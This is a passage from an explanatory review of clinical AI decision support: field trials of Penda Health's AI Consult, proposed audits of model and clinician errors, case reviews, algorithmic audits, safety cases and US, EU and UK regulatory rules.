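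*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers almost 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the assistant. It ran silently for the others, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit came from.

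| Type of error | Relative reduction with the assistant (95% confidence interval) | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22–41%) | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% (1–19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7–24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7–18%) | 14 |

These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. In the group that saw them, the share of visits in which the assistant's first response to any part of the notes was red fell from 45% to 35%, while in the other group it stayed between 45% and 50%. The assistant gives its first response before the clinician has seen any advice on that part of the visit, so the fall suggests that clinicians were avoiding common mistakes unprompted. However, the same language model checked the notes for those mistakes,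 so some clinicians may only have learned to write notes that it wouldn't flag.

The clinicians learned to avoid their own mistakes, not the assistant's. If the assistant repeatedly gave the same wrong advice, clinicians could learn to repeat it in the same way. This happened in a study by Vicente and Matute, where participants kept making an AI's mistakes after it was switched off.

The effect of the alerts themselves is uncertain. From March, Penda coached the clinicians who had the assistant and told them how their responses to red alerts compared with their colleagues'. In the month before the coaching, treatment errors were only 4% lower in their group, a difference that could be due to chance. The physicians judged care from the notes alone, and clinicians with the assistant wrote longer notes, so better record-keeping may account for part of the improvement. Pairs of physicians agreed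 only modestly on which visits contained errors. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### The assistant's own recurring errors

An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of its consultations from July to September 2024. Some of its mistakes followed describable patterns. It misread local abbreviations, for example taking "FGC" ("fair general condition") to mean female genital circumcision. It treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although this is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. It also recommended tests the clinics did not offer and medicines not on local lists.

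The reviewers judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation. In 67 of these cases (58%), the final notes fully or partly reflected the harmful advice. Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on beneficial advice only 22% of the time. Follow-up reviews found that none of the harmful advice led to an adverse outcome for a patient.

The 58% figure probably overstates how often the advice misled clinicians. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that the assistant had often endorsed a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. In those cases the assistant did not introduce the error, but it failed to provide a second judgement. Seeing the patient in person did not prevent the error if the clinician did not know that the treatment was wrong.

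Penda dealt with many recurring problems by changing the instructions and software around GPT-4o. While developing the later version, Penda's staff found that the assistant raised too many red alerts about incomplete patient histories, so they gave it examples of which omissions were serious enough to justify one. They told it not to request tests that the clinics lacked. They also fixed a fault in which acknowledging one alert could trigger another before the clinician had finished writing.

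Clinicians helped to find these problems through surveys, group discussions and visits in which Penda staff watched them work. In the 2025 study, clinicians rated only an eighth of all responses. They marked about 13% of those as unhelpful in the first two weeks and between 4% and 7% in later weeks. Some errors remained. One clinician complained that the assistant gave a red alert for prescribing injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

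According to Korom and colleagues, physicians also found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the assistant's final assessment of the treatment was green, and diagnostic errors in 21% of visits where its final assessment of the diagnosis was green. These figures include visits where the clinician never saw the green light, so they do not show whether green lights made clinicians less careful.

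### A trial that followed patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later tested whether the assistant improved patients' health in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death, emergency care and return visits for unresolved symptoms.

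Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the assistant and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

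Independent physicians reviewed 2,000 of the visits and again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans better with the assistant. This time, clinicians received no extra incentives to follow its advice. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in many of the same clinics, so some clinicians working without the assistant may already have learned from it. That would shrink the difference between the groups.

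The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and another 4.0% neutral. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians judged these decisions unjustified in 716 cases. Only 82 alerts were unsafe, inappropriate or neutral, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions concerned sound advice. Clinicians at Penda therefore erred more often by neglecting good alerts than by following bad ones. Because only 42 alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, the trial provides little evidence of how reliably clinicians would reject a recurring error.

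### Why field and laboratory results differ

The Allegheny workers appear to have coped better with wrong scores than the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment did with biased predictions, but the two studies made different comparisons. Jabbour and colleagues compared decisions made with and without the predictions, while De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions about families whose displayed scores were right with decisions about families whose scores were wrong. Nobody knows how the workers would have decided about the families with wrong scores if they had seen no score. They may have corrected some of the errors and still made worse decisions than they would have unaided.

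The errors were also easier to check at the hotline, where a worker could find missing history by opening a family's records. A written case offered nothing further to look up. Besides risk, hotline workers considered the allegation itself and whether anyone had recently investigated the family, so the county did not expect them to follow every score. A person in an experiment that asks only for a diagnosis has fewer reasons to depart from the advice.

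Accountability may also have helped. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that automation bias is weaker when people have to answer to others for their decisions, and hotline staff needed a supervisor's approval to override a mandatory flag.

Each type of study has a different limitation. At the hotline, the glitch did not affect families at random. A false zero changes the data only for a family whose true value is not zero, so families with understated scores probably had more worrying histories than other families with the same displayed score. The Penda studies randomly assigned clinicians but not the assistant's mistakes, which may have been more common in difficult cases. Laboratory researchers can assign errors at random, but they also decide what participants can look up, which may determine whether people seem able to compensate for the errors.

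None of these field studies tested whether telling workers about a specific error pattern improved their decisions. An organisation that discovers a fault could test this without giving anyone false advice. While preparing the repair, it could warn its teams in a random order and compare the decisions of warned and not-yet-warned teams on the affected cases. This would be ethical only if the errors were not dangerous enough to require warning everyone immediately.

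## Local audits and case reviews

A hospital's patients, equipment and staff differ from those in a model's published tests, so the hospital has to look for error patterns in its own cases. It can run the model on a sample of cases before deployment and investigate individual failures afterwards. If the model is frozen, the patterns staff find will usually remain until the version changes, so the findings stay useful for longer than they would if the model kept changing.

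### The paired-error audit

Most validation studies measure how often a model is wrong. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals also measure how often the model and their own clinicians are wrong on the same cases. Their audit has four steps:

1. A clinician records a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's output.
2. The hospital runs the locked model on the same information.
3. Reviewers score both answers against a reference standard chosen in advance.
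4. The reviewers sort the cases into four groups, according to who was right.

In their worked example of 1,000 cases, the groups are:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The model could help correct the 80 clinician-only errors. The 60 model-only errors are a risk, because a clinician who followed the model would replace a right answer with a wrong one. In the other 15 cases, neither would correct the other.

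The clinicians are wrong on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases (9.5% × 7.5%), or about seven in 1,000. The actual rate is 2.1 times as high, and the excess is the covariance described in the section on theory. The correlation between their errors is only about 0.10, but when errors are rare, even a weak correlation can double the number of shared errors.

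Working alone, the clinicians correctly judge 60 (80%) of the 75 cases the model gets wrong. They may catch fewer of these errors when they see the model's answer first, so Amoei and colleagues recommend a second audit in which clinicians use the model. They also recommend sending disagreements to an independent second clinician. In the example, this would apply to at least 140 of the 1,000 cases.

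### The no-go threshold

Before the audit, the hospital decides how much overlap it will accept. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, rejecting a model if the rate of shared errors is more than 1.2 times the rate expected if the errors were unrelated. Here the limit is 0.855%. The observed rate is 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 2.5%. The whole interval is above the limit, so the model fails.

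If the interval includes the limit, the audit is inconclusive, and the hospital has to review more cases or restrict the model's use. This will happen often. Amoei and colleagues calculate that even if a clinician's and a model's errors were truly unrelated, the pair would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

These figures fit a rule that the model passes only if the whole interval is below the limit. With 1,000 cases, the hospital should expect about seven shared errors, but the interval is so wide that the model passes only with two or fewer. With 20,000 cases, the expected number is 142.5 and the model passes with up to 145, so its chance of passing is slightly better than even. By the same calculation, the hospital would need about 40,000 cases for the model to have a 90% chance of passing.

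An audit of 1,000 cases can reveal a large overlap between errors, but it can almost never confirm that the errors are unrelated. At ten minutes per case, reviewing 1,000 cases would take about 170 hours, and reviewing 20,000 would take about 3,300 hours.

The ratio can also favour the worse of two models. Suppose a second model is wrong on 20% of cases, but its errors are unrelated to the clinicians'. It would share 19 errors per 1,000 cases with them, more than the first model's 15, yet it would meet the limit that the first model fails. Amoei and colleagues set a separate accuracy requirement, which would probably exclude the second model. A hospital could also limit the number of shared errors directly, as they suggest for cases where an error could cause serious harm.

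The hospital has to break the four groups down by type of case to find an error pattern. It could then restrict the model to the types where the overlap is small. But a subgroup that makes up 5% of patients contributes only 50 cases to an audit of 1,000, and fewer than one shared error if the errors are unrelated. Auditors who suspect a problem in a subgroup need to collect extra cases from it.

Some organisations will not have a reference standard. A child-welfare agency, for example, could ask workers to record a decision before they see a risk score, but it often cannot learn whether those decisions were right for the families it did not investigate. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published the four-way breakdown for its own clinicians and a locked language model, so the audit is still a proposal.

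### Complementarity drift

A model can become more accurate on average but less useful for catching its users' mistakes. Amoei and colleagues call this complementarity drift. In the hypothetical example below, an update removes a third of the model's errors, but more of the remaining errors are in cases the clinicians also get wrong.

| Per 1,000 cases | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors | 75 | 50 |
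| Clinician errors, working alone | 95 | 95 |
| Shared errors | 15 | 30 |
| Share of model errors that clinicians judge correctly | 80% | 40% |
| Clinician errors on which the model is right | 80 | 65 |

Even if the hospital resolved every disagreement correctly, the remaining errors would double from 15 to 30. A globally compatible update makes only errors that the old version also made, so it could not cause this increase unless the clinicians changed too.

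Freezing the model prevents drift through updates, but the clinicians who use it can still change. They may start deferring to the model or, like the participants in Vicente and Matute's experiments, repeat its mistakes even when they work without it. Amoei and colleagues therefore want clinicians to record their own judgement in every case before they see the model's output. This takes time, but the recorded judgements supply the data for later audits.

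Hospitals would then repeat the count on samples from everyday practice. Amoei and colleagues treat a rise in shared errors, or a fall in the number of clinician errors the model catches, as a sign of drift. But the number caught can also fall because clinicians make fewer errors. Clinicians at Penda Health, for example, seem to have learned to avoid mistakes that the assistant had flagged. The share of clinician errors that the model catches is therefore a better measure than the number.

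### Reviewing individual failures

Surgeons hold morbidity and mortality conferences to reconstruct deaths and complications and learn from them without blaming individuals. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) adapts these conferences to failures of clinical AI, including near misses.

A review starts when a clinician reports a problem or someone finds one in a patient's chart or through monitoring. The clinician fills in a form with the clinical situation, the input, the model's output, what a safe output would have been, and the actual or potential harm. Staff preserve the evidence, including the model version and any logs. A panel then classifies the event and assigns a corrective action to a named person, with a deadline.

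Investigators who have the exact input can rerun the frozen model on it, several times for a language model, to see whether the error is its usual answer. Mui and colleagues recommend going ahead with the review even if the input or model version is missing, and recording the gap as a weakness to fix.

One of their example cases concerns methotrexate, which people with rheumatoid arthritis normally take once a week. A 54-year-old woman asks her new doctor for a refill. Records from her previous clinic list a 10 mg dose but no schedule, and the label on her pill bottle says to take it daily. The model, Claude Opus 4.7, recommends refilling the prescription at 10 mg a day, with follow-up blood tests in six weeks. Taken daily, the drug can damage the liver and blood cells and can kill. The panel would classify the event in four parts:

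| Part | Meaning | Methotrexate case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition that exposed the weakness | Incomplete records and a bottle labelled "daily" |
| Mechanism | How the model or workflow created the risk | The model accepted the label and missed a well-known dosing hazard |
| Clinical pathway | The effect on care | A prescription that could cause severe poisoning if the doctor accepted it |
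| Corrective action | The remedy | An automatic check on methotrexate frequency and pharmacist review of high-risk refills, among others |

Separating the trigger from the mechanism helps the panel choose a remedy. Better record transfer would remove this trigger, but the model could make the same mistake whenever a patient misremembers the schedule. An automatic frequency check would catch the error in both cases. Another general instruction would probably be less reliable, because the model's standing prompt already included an instruction to name any missing information that could change its recommendation.

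Mui and colleagues tested the classification on this case and four others. Two clinicians independently made four classifications for each case and agreed on all 20. This is weak evidence because the clinicians' initials match those of two of the paper's authors, and because the cases were written examples given to language models, each with a clear fault and a complete record of the input. Real reports will often be incomplete or have several possible causes.

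The 20 classifications also come from only five cases. Counted by case, full agreement on five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as about 48%. The exercise also did not test whether reviews prevent failures from recurring, which is their purpose. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs testing in practice.

### From reports to an error pattern

A single report shows that a model can make an error, but not how often it does. To find a pattern, reviewers compare the triggers and mechanisms of errors across many reports. In the other four example cases, the input contained a fact that should have changed the recommendation. For instance, a model recommended an antibiotic that interacts dangerously with warfarin, although the input stated that the patient was taking warfarin. Another model renewed a contraceptive containing oestrogen for a woman who had previously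 had a blood clot.

A reviewer might summarise these cases as "overlooks a stated fact that should change a routine prescription". The cases involve two models and are illustrations, so they do not show that either model has this pattern. With real reports, the hospital would need to test whether the description holds on new cases, as with patterns from slice discovery. It could write 100 prescription requests, half with such a fact and half without, and run the frozen model on them all. The results would give an error rate, which cannot be calculated from reports alone because nobody reports the cases the model handles well.

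Under-reporting can prevent anyone from noticing a pattern of errors. Mui and colleagues warn that staff are less likely to identify a near miss if they don't recognise that AI played a part. Even when they do, a doctor who notices a wrong dose may correct it without reporting it.

Suppose a model makes the same error 40 times a year in one hospital. Clinicians notice 32 of the errors, report one in ten of those, and mention the AI in half of their reports. The hospital then receives one or two reports a year that mention the AI, and reviewers could easily take them for isolated mistakes. Ten such hospitals using the same frozen model would have about 16 a year if they pooled their reports. Mui and colleagues suggest shared collections of anonymised cases, separate from the legal reporting duties covered in the next section.

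Pooling does not help with errors that nobody notices. In the paired-error example, clinicians could report many of the 60 model-only errors, but they would usually accept the 15 shared ones as correct. A hospital that relies on reports might discover those shared errors only after a patient was harmed.

### The medical algorithmic audit

Auditors can also search for failures before anyone reports them. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, adapt an earlier method for auditing AI to medicine. Their term for a systematic error is "failure mode". They also count a correct answer as an error if the model clearly reached it in a flawed way, because it is likely to be wrong on later cases. The audit has five stages:

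1. Auditors define what the model is for, what benefit it should bring and which outcomes would be unacceptable.
2. They map how the model fits into care and list the ways it could fail. They rank these risks by severity, by likelihood and, where useful, by how easily staff would detect the failure.
3. They collect test data, earlier evaluations and a description of the training data.
4. They test the model.
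5. They decide whether the hospital can keep using it and with what safeguards.

During testing, auditors examine individual errors for common features and compare results across subgroups. They may also alter inputs to see what makes the model fail. Some subgroups, such as those based on age and sex, come from standard data, but separating X-rays with a chest drain from those without may require someone to label the images. Liu and colleagues describe a model for detecting collapsed lungs whose AUC was 0.94 on X-rays with a drain and 0.77 on those without.

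### The hip-fracture audit

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues applied the method to their own model for detecting hip fractures in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022). They had trained the model on 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. On 400 other images from the hospital, half with fractures, it had an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. Its sensitivity of 95.5% and specificity of 99.5% were higher than those of any doctor in the study.

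The researchers then tested the model on 81 images from Stanford University Medical Center in California. The AUC was still 0.980, but sensitivity at the same threshold fell to 75.0%. The model missed ten of 40 fractures, compared with nine of 200 in Adelaide. To raise sensitivity at Stanford to about 97%, the researchers had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001, which reduced specificity from 100% to 87.8%.

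The lead researcher wrote in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2021) that the team had no reasonable explanation for the shift. If all patients' scores fall together, the AUC stays the same even though many patients with fractures drop below the threshold, so a hospital that checked only the AUC would not notice.

Comparisons by age, sex and type of fracture revealed no unusual weakness. A radiologist then reviewed the model's ten errors in the Adelaide test and noticed that several involved abnormal bones. The team relabelled the images and found six cases with either Paget's disease, which disrupts normal bone growth, or a severely deformed hip joint. The model was wrong on half of these, compared with 2.5% of all 400 cases.

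With only six cases, the true error rate in this subgroup could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. If the ten errors were spread at random across all cases, the chance that three or more would be among these six would be roughly one in 5,000. That figure overstates the evidence, because the radiologist looked for any common feature and would probably have noticed a different one if chance had produced it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, and Liu and colleagues recommend confirming such findings in a larger sample.

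The model also missed a badly displaced fracture that a doctor would normally see at once. Heatmaps suggested that the model concentrated on the inner edge of the upper thigh bone, which forms part of a smooth curve in a healthy hip. The displaced pieces may have formed a similar curve by chance, but one case is not enough to establish a failure mode.

### Acting on the findings

Developers can retrain the model, change its threshold or narrow its approved use. A hospital that cannot change the model can require closer human review, exclude certain patients or stop using it. For the hip-fracture model, the auditors proposed monitoring patients with deformed bones and excluding them if further cases confirmed the problem.

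Excluding a group of patients works only if staff can identify them before the model produces its answer. A radiographer may notice a deformed hip on the image, but might not know that a patient has Paget's disease. Liu and colleagues also warn that exclusion could create a two-tier service in which the excluded patients receive worse care.

One proposal is for hospitals to agree in advance on a minimum performance level and withdraw the model immediately if it falls below it. Staff then do not have to debate after a failure what counts as unacceptable. However, withdrawing the model suddenly can also cause harm if the hospital no longer has enough people to do the work without it.

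Liu and colleagues say hospitals should report errors even when their own staff prevented harm, because other hospitals may lack the same safeguards. If the model is frozen, one hospital's report could reveal a failure that already exists at every other site using the same version.

### A standard set of tests

In the medical algorithmic audit, experts decide what to test. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides a fixed set of tests to use before deployment, with free software to run them. The table lists the main test in each category. "Sensitivity" here means how much decisions depend on the threshold, not the share of ill patients a model flags.

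| Category | Main test | Default limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Share of decisions that change when the same clinical facts are recorded differently | Below 5% |
| Inclusivity | Difference in AUC between the best and worst demographic groups | At most 0.05 |
| Sensitivity | Largest share of decisions that change when the threshold moves between 0.10 and 0.90 | At most 10% |
| Equity | Correlation between scores and a separate measure of medical need | At least 0.70 |
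| Deployability | Time to score a full batch of patients | At most half a second |

A model passes each statistical test only if the whole confidence interval is on the acceptable side of the limit, as in the paired-error audit. If the interval includes the limit, the result is inconclusive. The equity result does not count towards the overall verdict, because it depends on the chosen measure of need. The equity result would still be worth calculating for a model that, like the US risk score, was trained on a proxy label.

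Bellibatlu and colleagues applied the tests to one artificial and six real health datasets. On records of 99,492 hospital stays by people with diabetes, almost no decisions changed in the reliability test, but the AUC differed by 0.26 between demographic groups. Moving the threshold changed up to 49% of decisions.

The default limit for threshold changes seems too strict. Patients differ in risk, so a good model should give many of them intermediate scores, and moving the threshold from 0.10 to 0.90 will change many decisions. A model could pass by giving nearly everyone an extreme score, even if many of those scores were wrong. The software also reports results for the narrower range 0.30 to 0.70, which is more useful to a hospital that expects only modest adjustments. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe all the limits as starting values that users should adapt.

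RISED would not have found the hip-fracture model's possible weakness on patients with Paget's disease unless someone had already labelled those patients. Even then, six patients would have been too few, because subgroups of fewer than 30 do not count towards the verdict. The tests also do not assess clinicians, so a model could pass them all even if the clinicians meant to check it would make most of the same errors.

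### Staff, cost and sample size

RISED needs the least time from clinicians if a hospital already has suitable records with known outcomes, because it is mostly automated. Even a large dataset may not give a clear answer, however. RISED's results were inconclusive on data from a US health survey of 4,096 people.

Reviewing errors by hand can reveal patterns with much less data. The Adelaide radiologist examined only ten errors, although finding them took 400 images with confirmed diagnoses. Checking whether abnormal bones cause errors would take many more labelled images. The paired-error audit needs the most data, because each case requires an independent clinical judgement as well as a reliable answer.

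Liu and colleagues do not specify who should conduct these audits. Auditing requires clinical, statistical and computing skills, which medical schools rarely teach together. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists recommends that imaging departments appoint a suitably trained radiologist to audit their AI regularly, but such radiologists are scarce. In *The Medical Algorithmic Audit*, Kale, Liu and Denniston (2022) planned to interview staff during an audit of a skin-cancer tool used at Birmingham hospitals in England. Their published protocol contains no results, so it does not show how much work an audit creates.

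Developers know the model and its training data best, but they have an interest in a favourable audit. The hip-fracture team audited its own model and published the weaknesses, though a company with a product to sell may be less open. Mui and colleagues want case reviews to be led by people independent of vendors and AI development. Liu and colleagues prefer joint audits by developers and users. They say developers should let hospitals submit their own test cases and see the outputs, which provides most of the benefit of direct access to the model.

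Small hospitals could share much of this work. If several use the same frozen version, one can search for failure modes and the others can check whether they have similar patients. Each hospital still has to set its own threshold, as the Stanford results illustrate. It also has to measure how often its own staff make the same errors as the model, because clinicians at different hospitals may find different cases difficult.

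## Safety cases and regulatory rules

After an audit finds a recurring error, someone has to decide whether the model is still safe enough to use. Safety engineers set out the reasoning for this decision in a safety case. Regulators decide how much of that reasoning a manufacturer or hospital must provide, and what must happen if the model proves unsafe.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, consider a safety case essential for clinical AI, partly because writing the argument down exposes hidden assumptions.

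Suppose a hospital claims in its safety case that a sepsis alert is safe on general wards. One supporting claim is that nurses catch the cases the alert misses after surgery, because the hospital has briefed them on this weakness. An attendance list from the briefing is evidence that the nurses received the warning, but not that they catch the missed cases, so a reviewer can ask for evidence that they do.

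Researchers at the University of York developed a method for building such arguments, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages:

1. Scoping: developers describe the setting and the hazards to which the model could contribute.
2. Safety requirements: they turn those hazards into requirements that they can test.
3. Data management: they show that the data are relevant, accurate, complete and balanced enough to meet the requirements.
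4. Model learning: they train the model and justify their choices.
5. Verification: they test the model against the requirements, using data they did not use in training.
6. Deployment: they test the model within the wider system and plan how to handle its errors in use.

Developers repeat earlier stages when a later one reveals a problem. They can turn a known error pattern into a requirement at the second stage, for example that a hip-fracture model must detect at least 90% of fractures in patients with deformed bones. The data used in the verification stage must then include enough of these patients to test whether the model meets the requirement.

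### Four hazards in sepsis treatment

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, an experimental model that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. The model was trained on intensive care records using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to choose the actions that lead to the highest total reward. Its reward originally depended on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission. According to Habli and colleagues, the AI Clinician uses 48 items from a patient's record to recommend a broad dose range for each drug every four hours.

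Experts disagree about the right doses in sepsis, so Festor and colleagues could not mark each recommendation right or wrong. Instead, they worked with clinicians to define four actions that are dangerous in particular circumstances. The table shows how often those circumstances arose in the records and how often clinicians took the dangerous action.

| Circumstances | Hazardous action | Decisions in these circumstances | Clinicians who took the action |
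|---|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| High blood pressure | The maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Very low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure, with signs of fluid overload | The maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37% |

Overall, clinicians took a hazardous action in 21,489 of 984,269 decisions, or 2.2%. The AI Clinician recommended a hazardous action in 20,079 of those decisions. It did better than the clinicians on three of the four hazards. The difference on the fourth, which arose only 661 times, was not statistically significant.

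The comparison probably makes the model look better than it is. Clinicians tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise relatively well, and may have judged treatment unnecessary. Some patients with a brain haemorrhage need unusually high blood pressure. Other patients were dying, and the researchers could not remove all of them from the data. The statistical test also treated every decision as independent, although many concerned the same patients, so it overstated how certain the differences were.

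### Changing the training objective

Festor and colleagues then retrained the model with a penalty for each hazardous action. Leaving aside the lower weight that such models give to later rewards, the new objective was:

total reward = reward for survival − 30 × number of hazardous actions

The researchers chose the 30 points by trial and error, as the amount needed to change the model's behaviour. The retrained model recommended a hazardous action in 18,929 decisions, 12% fewer than the clinicians took and about 6% fewer than the original model recommended.

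A penalty discourages an action but does not rule it out, and most of the hazardous recommendations remained. The four hazards depend only on recorded measurements and the recommended doses, so a fixed rule could have flagged every one of them. The rule could have blocked the recommendation or required the doctor to confirm it. Requiring confirmation would leave room for patients who need unusual treatment. Unlike a rule that only blocks a dose, retraining can teach the model to recommend a better one.

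Festor and colleagues also estimated the value of each way of treating patients: 99.5 for the original model, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the clinicians. They conclude that the model became safer without losing much performance. These estimates are weak evidence, because Festor and colleagues inferred the results of the model's advice from patients whom clinicians treated in their own way. The original AI Clinician earned 100 points for a survivor and lost 100 for a death. If these estimates use the same scale, 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died, and the clinicians should have scored about 60, not 0, given the 90-day death rate of around 20% that Habli and colleagues cite for such patients.

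### What the argument leaves open

The study covers only part of a safety case. Festor and colleagues did not address deployment, nor did they cover data management, which they had described in an earlier paper. They also report the overall counts for the training data, but AMLAS requires verification on separate data. They present the work as a necessary step and say that the AI Clinician was never meant for direct use on patients.

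Experts chose the four hazards in advance, so the argument provides little evidence about error patterns that nobody has thought of. Festor and colleagues list further hazards that a complete system should consider, such as giving extra fluid to patients with heart failure. Habli and colleagues note that hospitals cannot electronically record some of the fluid that patients lose, so the model may recommend more fluid when a doctor can see that the patient already has too much. The model also does not use the patient's earlier states to make recommendations, which could lead to sudden changes in vasopressor dose.

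The hazards that experts can name in advance, such as the extreme vasopressor doses in the simulation by Nagendran and colleagues, may also be the easiest for doctors to catch. Recurring errors that look plausible are harder to specify beforehand.

Once the model is in use, the doctor's response to it becomes part of the system, so Habli and colleagues argue that nobody can assure the model in isolation. They also say that a static safety case, written before deployment, cannot keep up with changes in patients, treatments and staff behaviour. They want developers to keep updating it with evidence from practice, including how clinicians come to rely on the model. Freezing the model prevents changes to the model itself, but not these changes in how and where it is used.

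### Four questions about the rules

Rules on AI rarely mention recurring errors by name. Their effect on these errors depends on whether they require anyone to look for errors in subgroups, tell users about them, show that telling users works, and correct or withdraw the model. The table shows the rules as of December 2026.

| Rules | Look for subgroup errors | Tell users | Show that telling them works | Trigger for correction or withdrawal |
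|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Recommended in draft guidance | Yes, for relevant hazards | Usability tests for some devices | Risk to health, or failure to meet legal requirements |
| EU AI Act (high-risk duties not yet in force) | Yes, for biases likely to cause harm or discrimination | Yes | No specific test | Breach of the Act, or a risk to health, safety or rights |
| UK devices and NHS software | No specific duty, but organisations must identify hazards | Yes, for remaining risks | Organisations must check that safety measures work, by a method they choose | Serious incidents, rising incident rates or unacceptable risk |
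| US bank models | No specific duty | Recommended | No | The bank's own performance limits |

### Medical devices in the United States

Under the FDA's ordinary rules, a manufacturer needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. These rules favour locked models, since a manufacturer can keep selling an unchanged version but may need permission to repair it.

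A predetermined change control plan reduces this obstacle. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans in 2022. The agency finalised its guidance in December 2024, with a new section on version control, as RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals, reported. It issued an updated version in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a manufacturer with an approved plan can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. The plan has three parts:

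- a description of the intended changes;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each new version, including the results it has to achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

The manufacturer of a hip-fracture model could, for example, plan to retrain it on more images of deformed bones. The protocol might require a sensitivity of 90% in that subgroup and a loss of no more than one percentage point in any other. A version that missed either target would not qualify for release under the plan. To relax a target or extend the model to a new use, the manufacturer would generally have to return to the FDA.

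The plan allows the manufacturer to repair an error but does not require it to. A company that finds retraining too expensive can leave the old version on the market if that version still meets the other rules.

The FDA's main advice on subgroup errors is still a draft. The 67-page document, published in January 2025, covers what manufacturers should submit and how they should manage AI devices throughout their life (summarised by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2025), as well as the user interface (Al-Faruque, 2025). It recommends that manufacturers report performance by subgroup, describe known limitations in the labelling and, where appropriate, plan to monitor performance after release.

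*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency moved the final version of the guidance from the second tier of its priorities, where an earlier list had put it, to the top tier for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. Manufacturers can depart from even final guidance of this kind if they meet the law in another way.

US law requires the labelling of a prescription device to state relevant hazards and precautions. For some devices, the FDA also expects a usability test, in which representative users attempt the tasks where a mistake could cause serious harm. Its 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 people from each group of users. Such a test can show that doctors find and understand a warning, but even if all 15 succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 18%. The test also does not measure whether diagnoses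 improve in the subgroup of patients affected by the error.

After release, manufacturers have to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they recurred. Hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions. The FDA defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, which may not cover a recurring error. If a model advertised as 95% sensitive misses half the fractures in a small subgroup, its average sensitivity may still be 95%, so the manufacturer could argue that it meets its specification. The FDA can order a recall when a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, but someone first has to recognise the pattern of errors.

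### Decision support outside the device rules

Some decision-support software escapes these rules altogether. Under a 2016 US law, software is not a device if it meets all of four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to health professionals about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
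- It lets those professionals review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

The last condition treats the user's ability to check the advice as a safeguard, but it does not require evidence that users succeed in checking it. In the experiments described earlier, clinicians often followed wrong advice even when they could see a heatmap or a written justification. The image models in those experiments would not qualify for the exemption, but a language model that explains its advice on a written case might.

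The same law excludes software for population health management and for predicting future use of care from past insurance claims. The US risk score that underestimated illness among Black patients had a similar purpose, so device rules would probably not have exposed its error.

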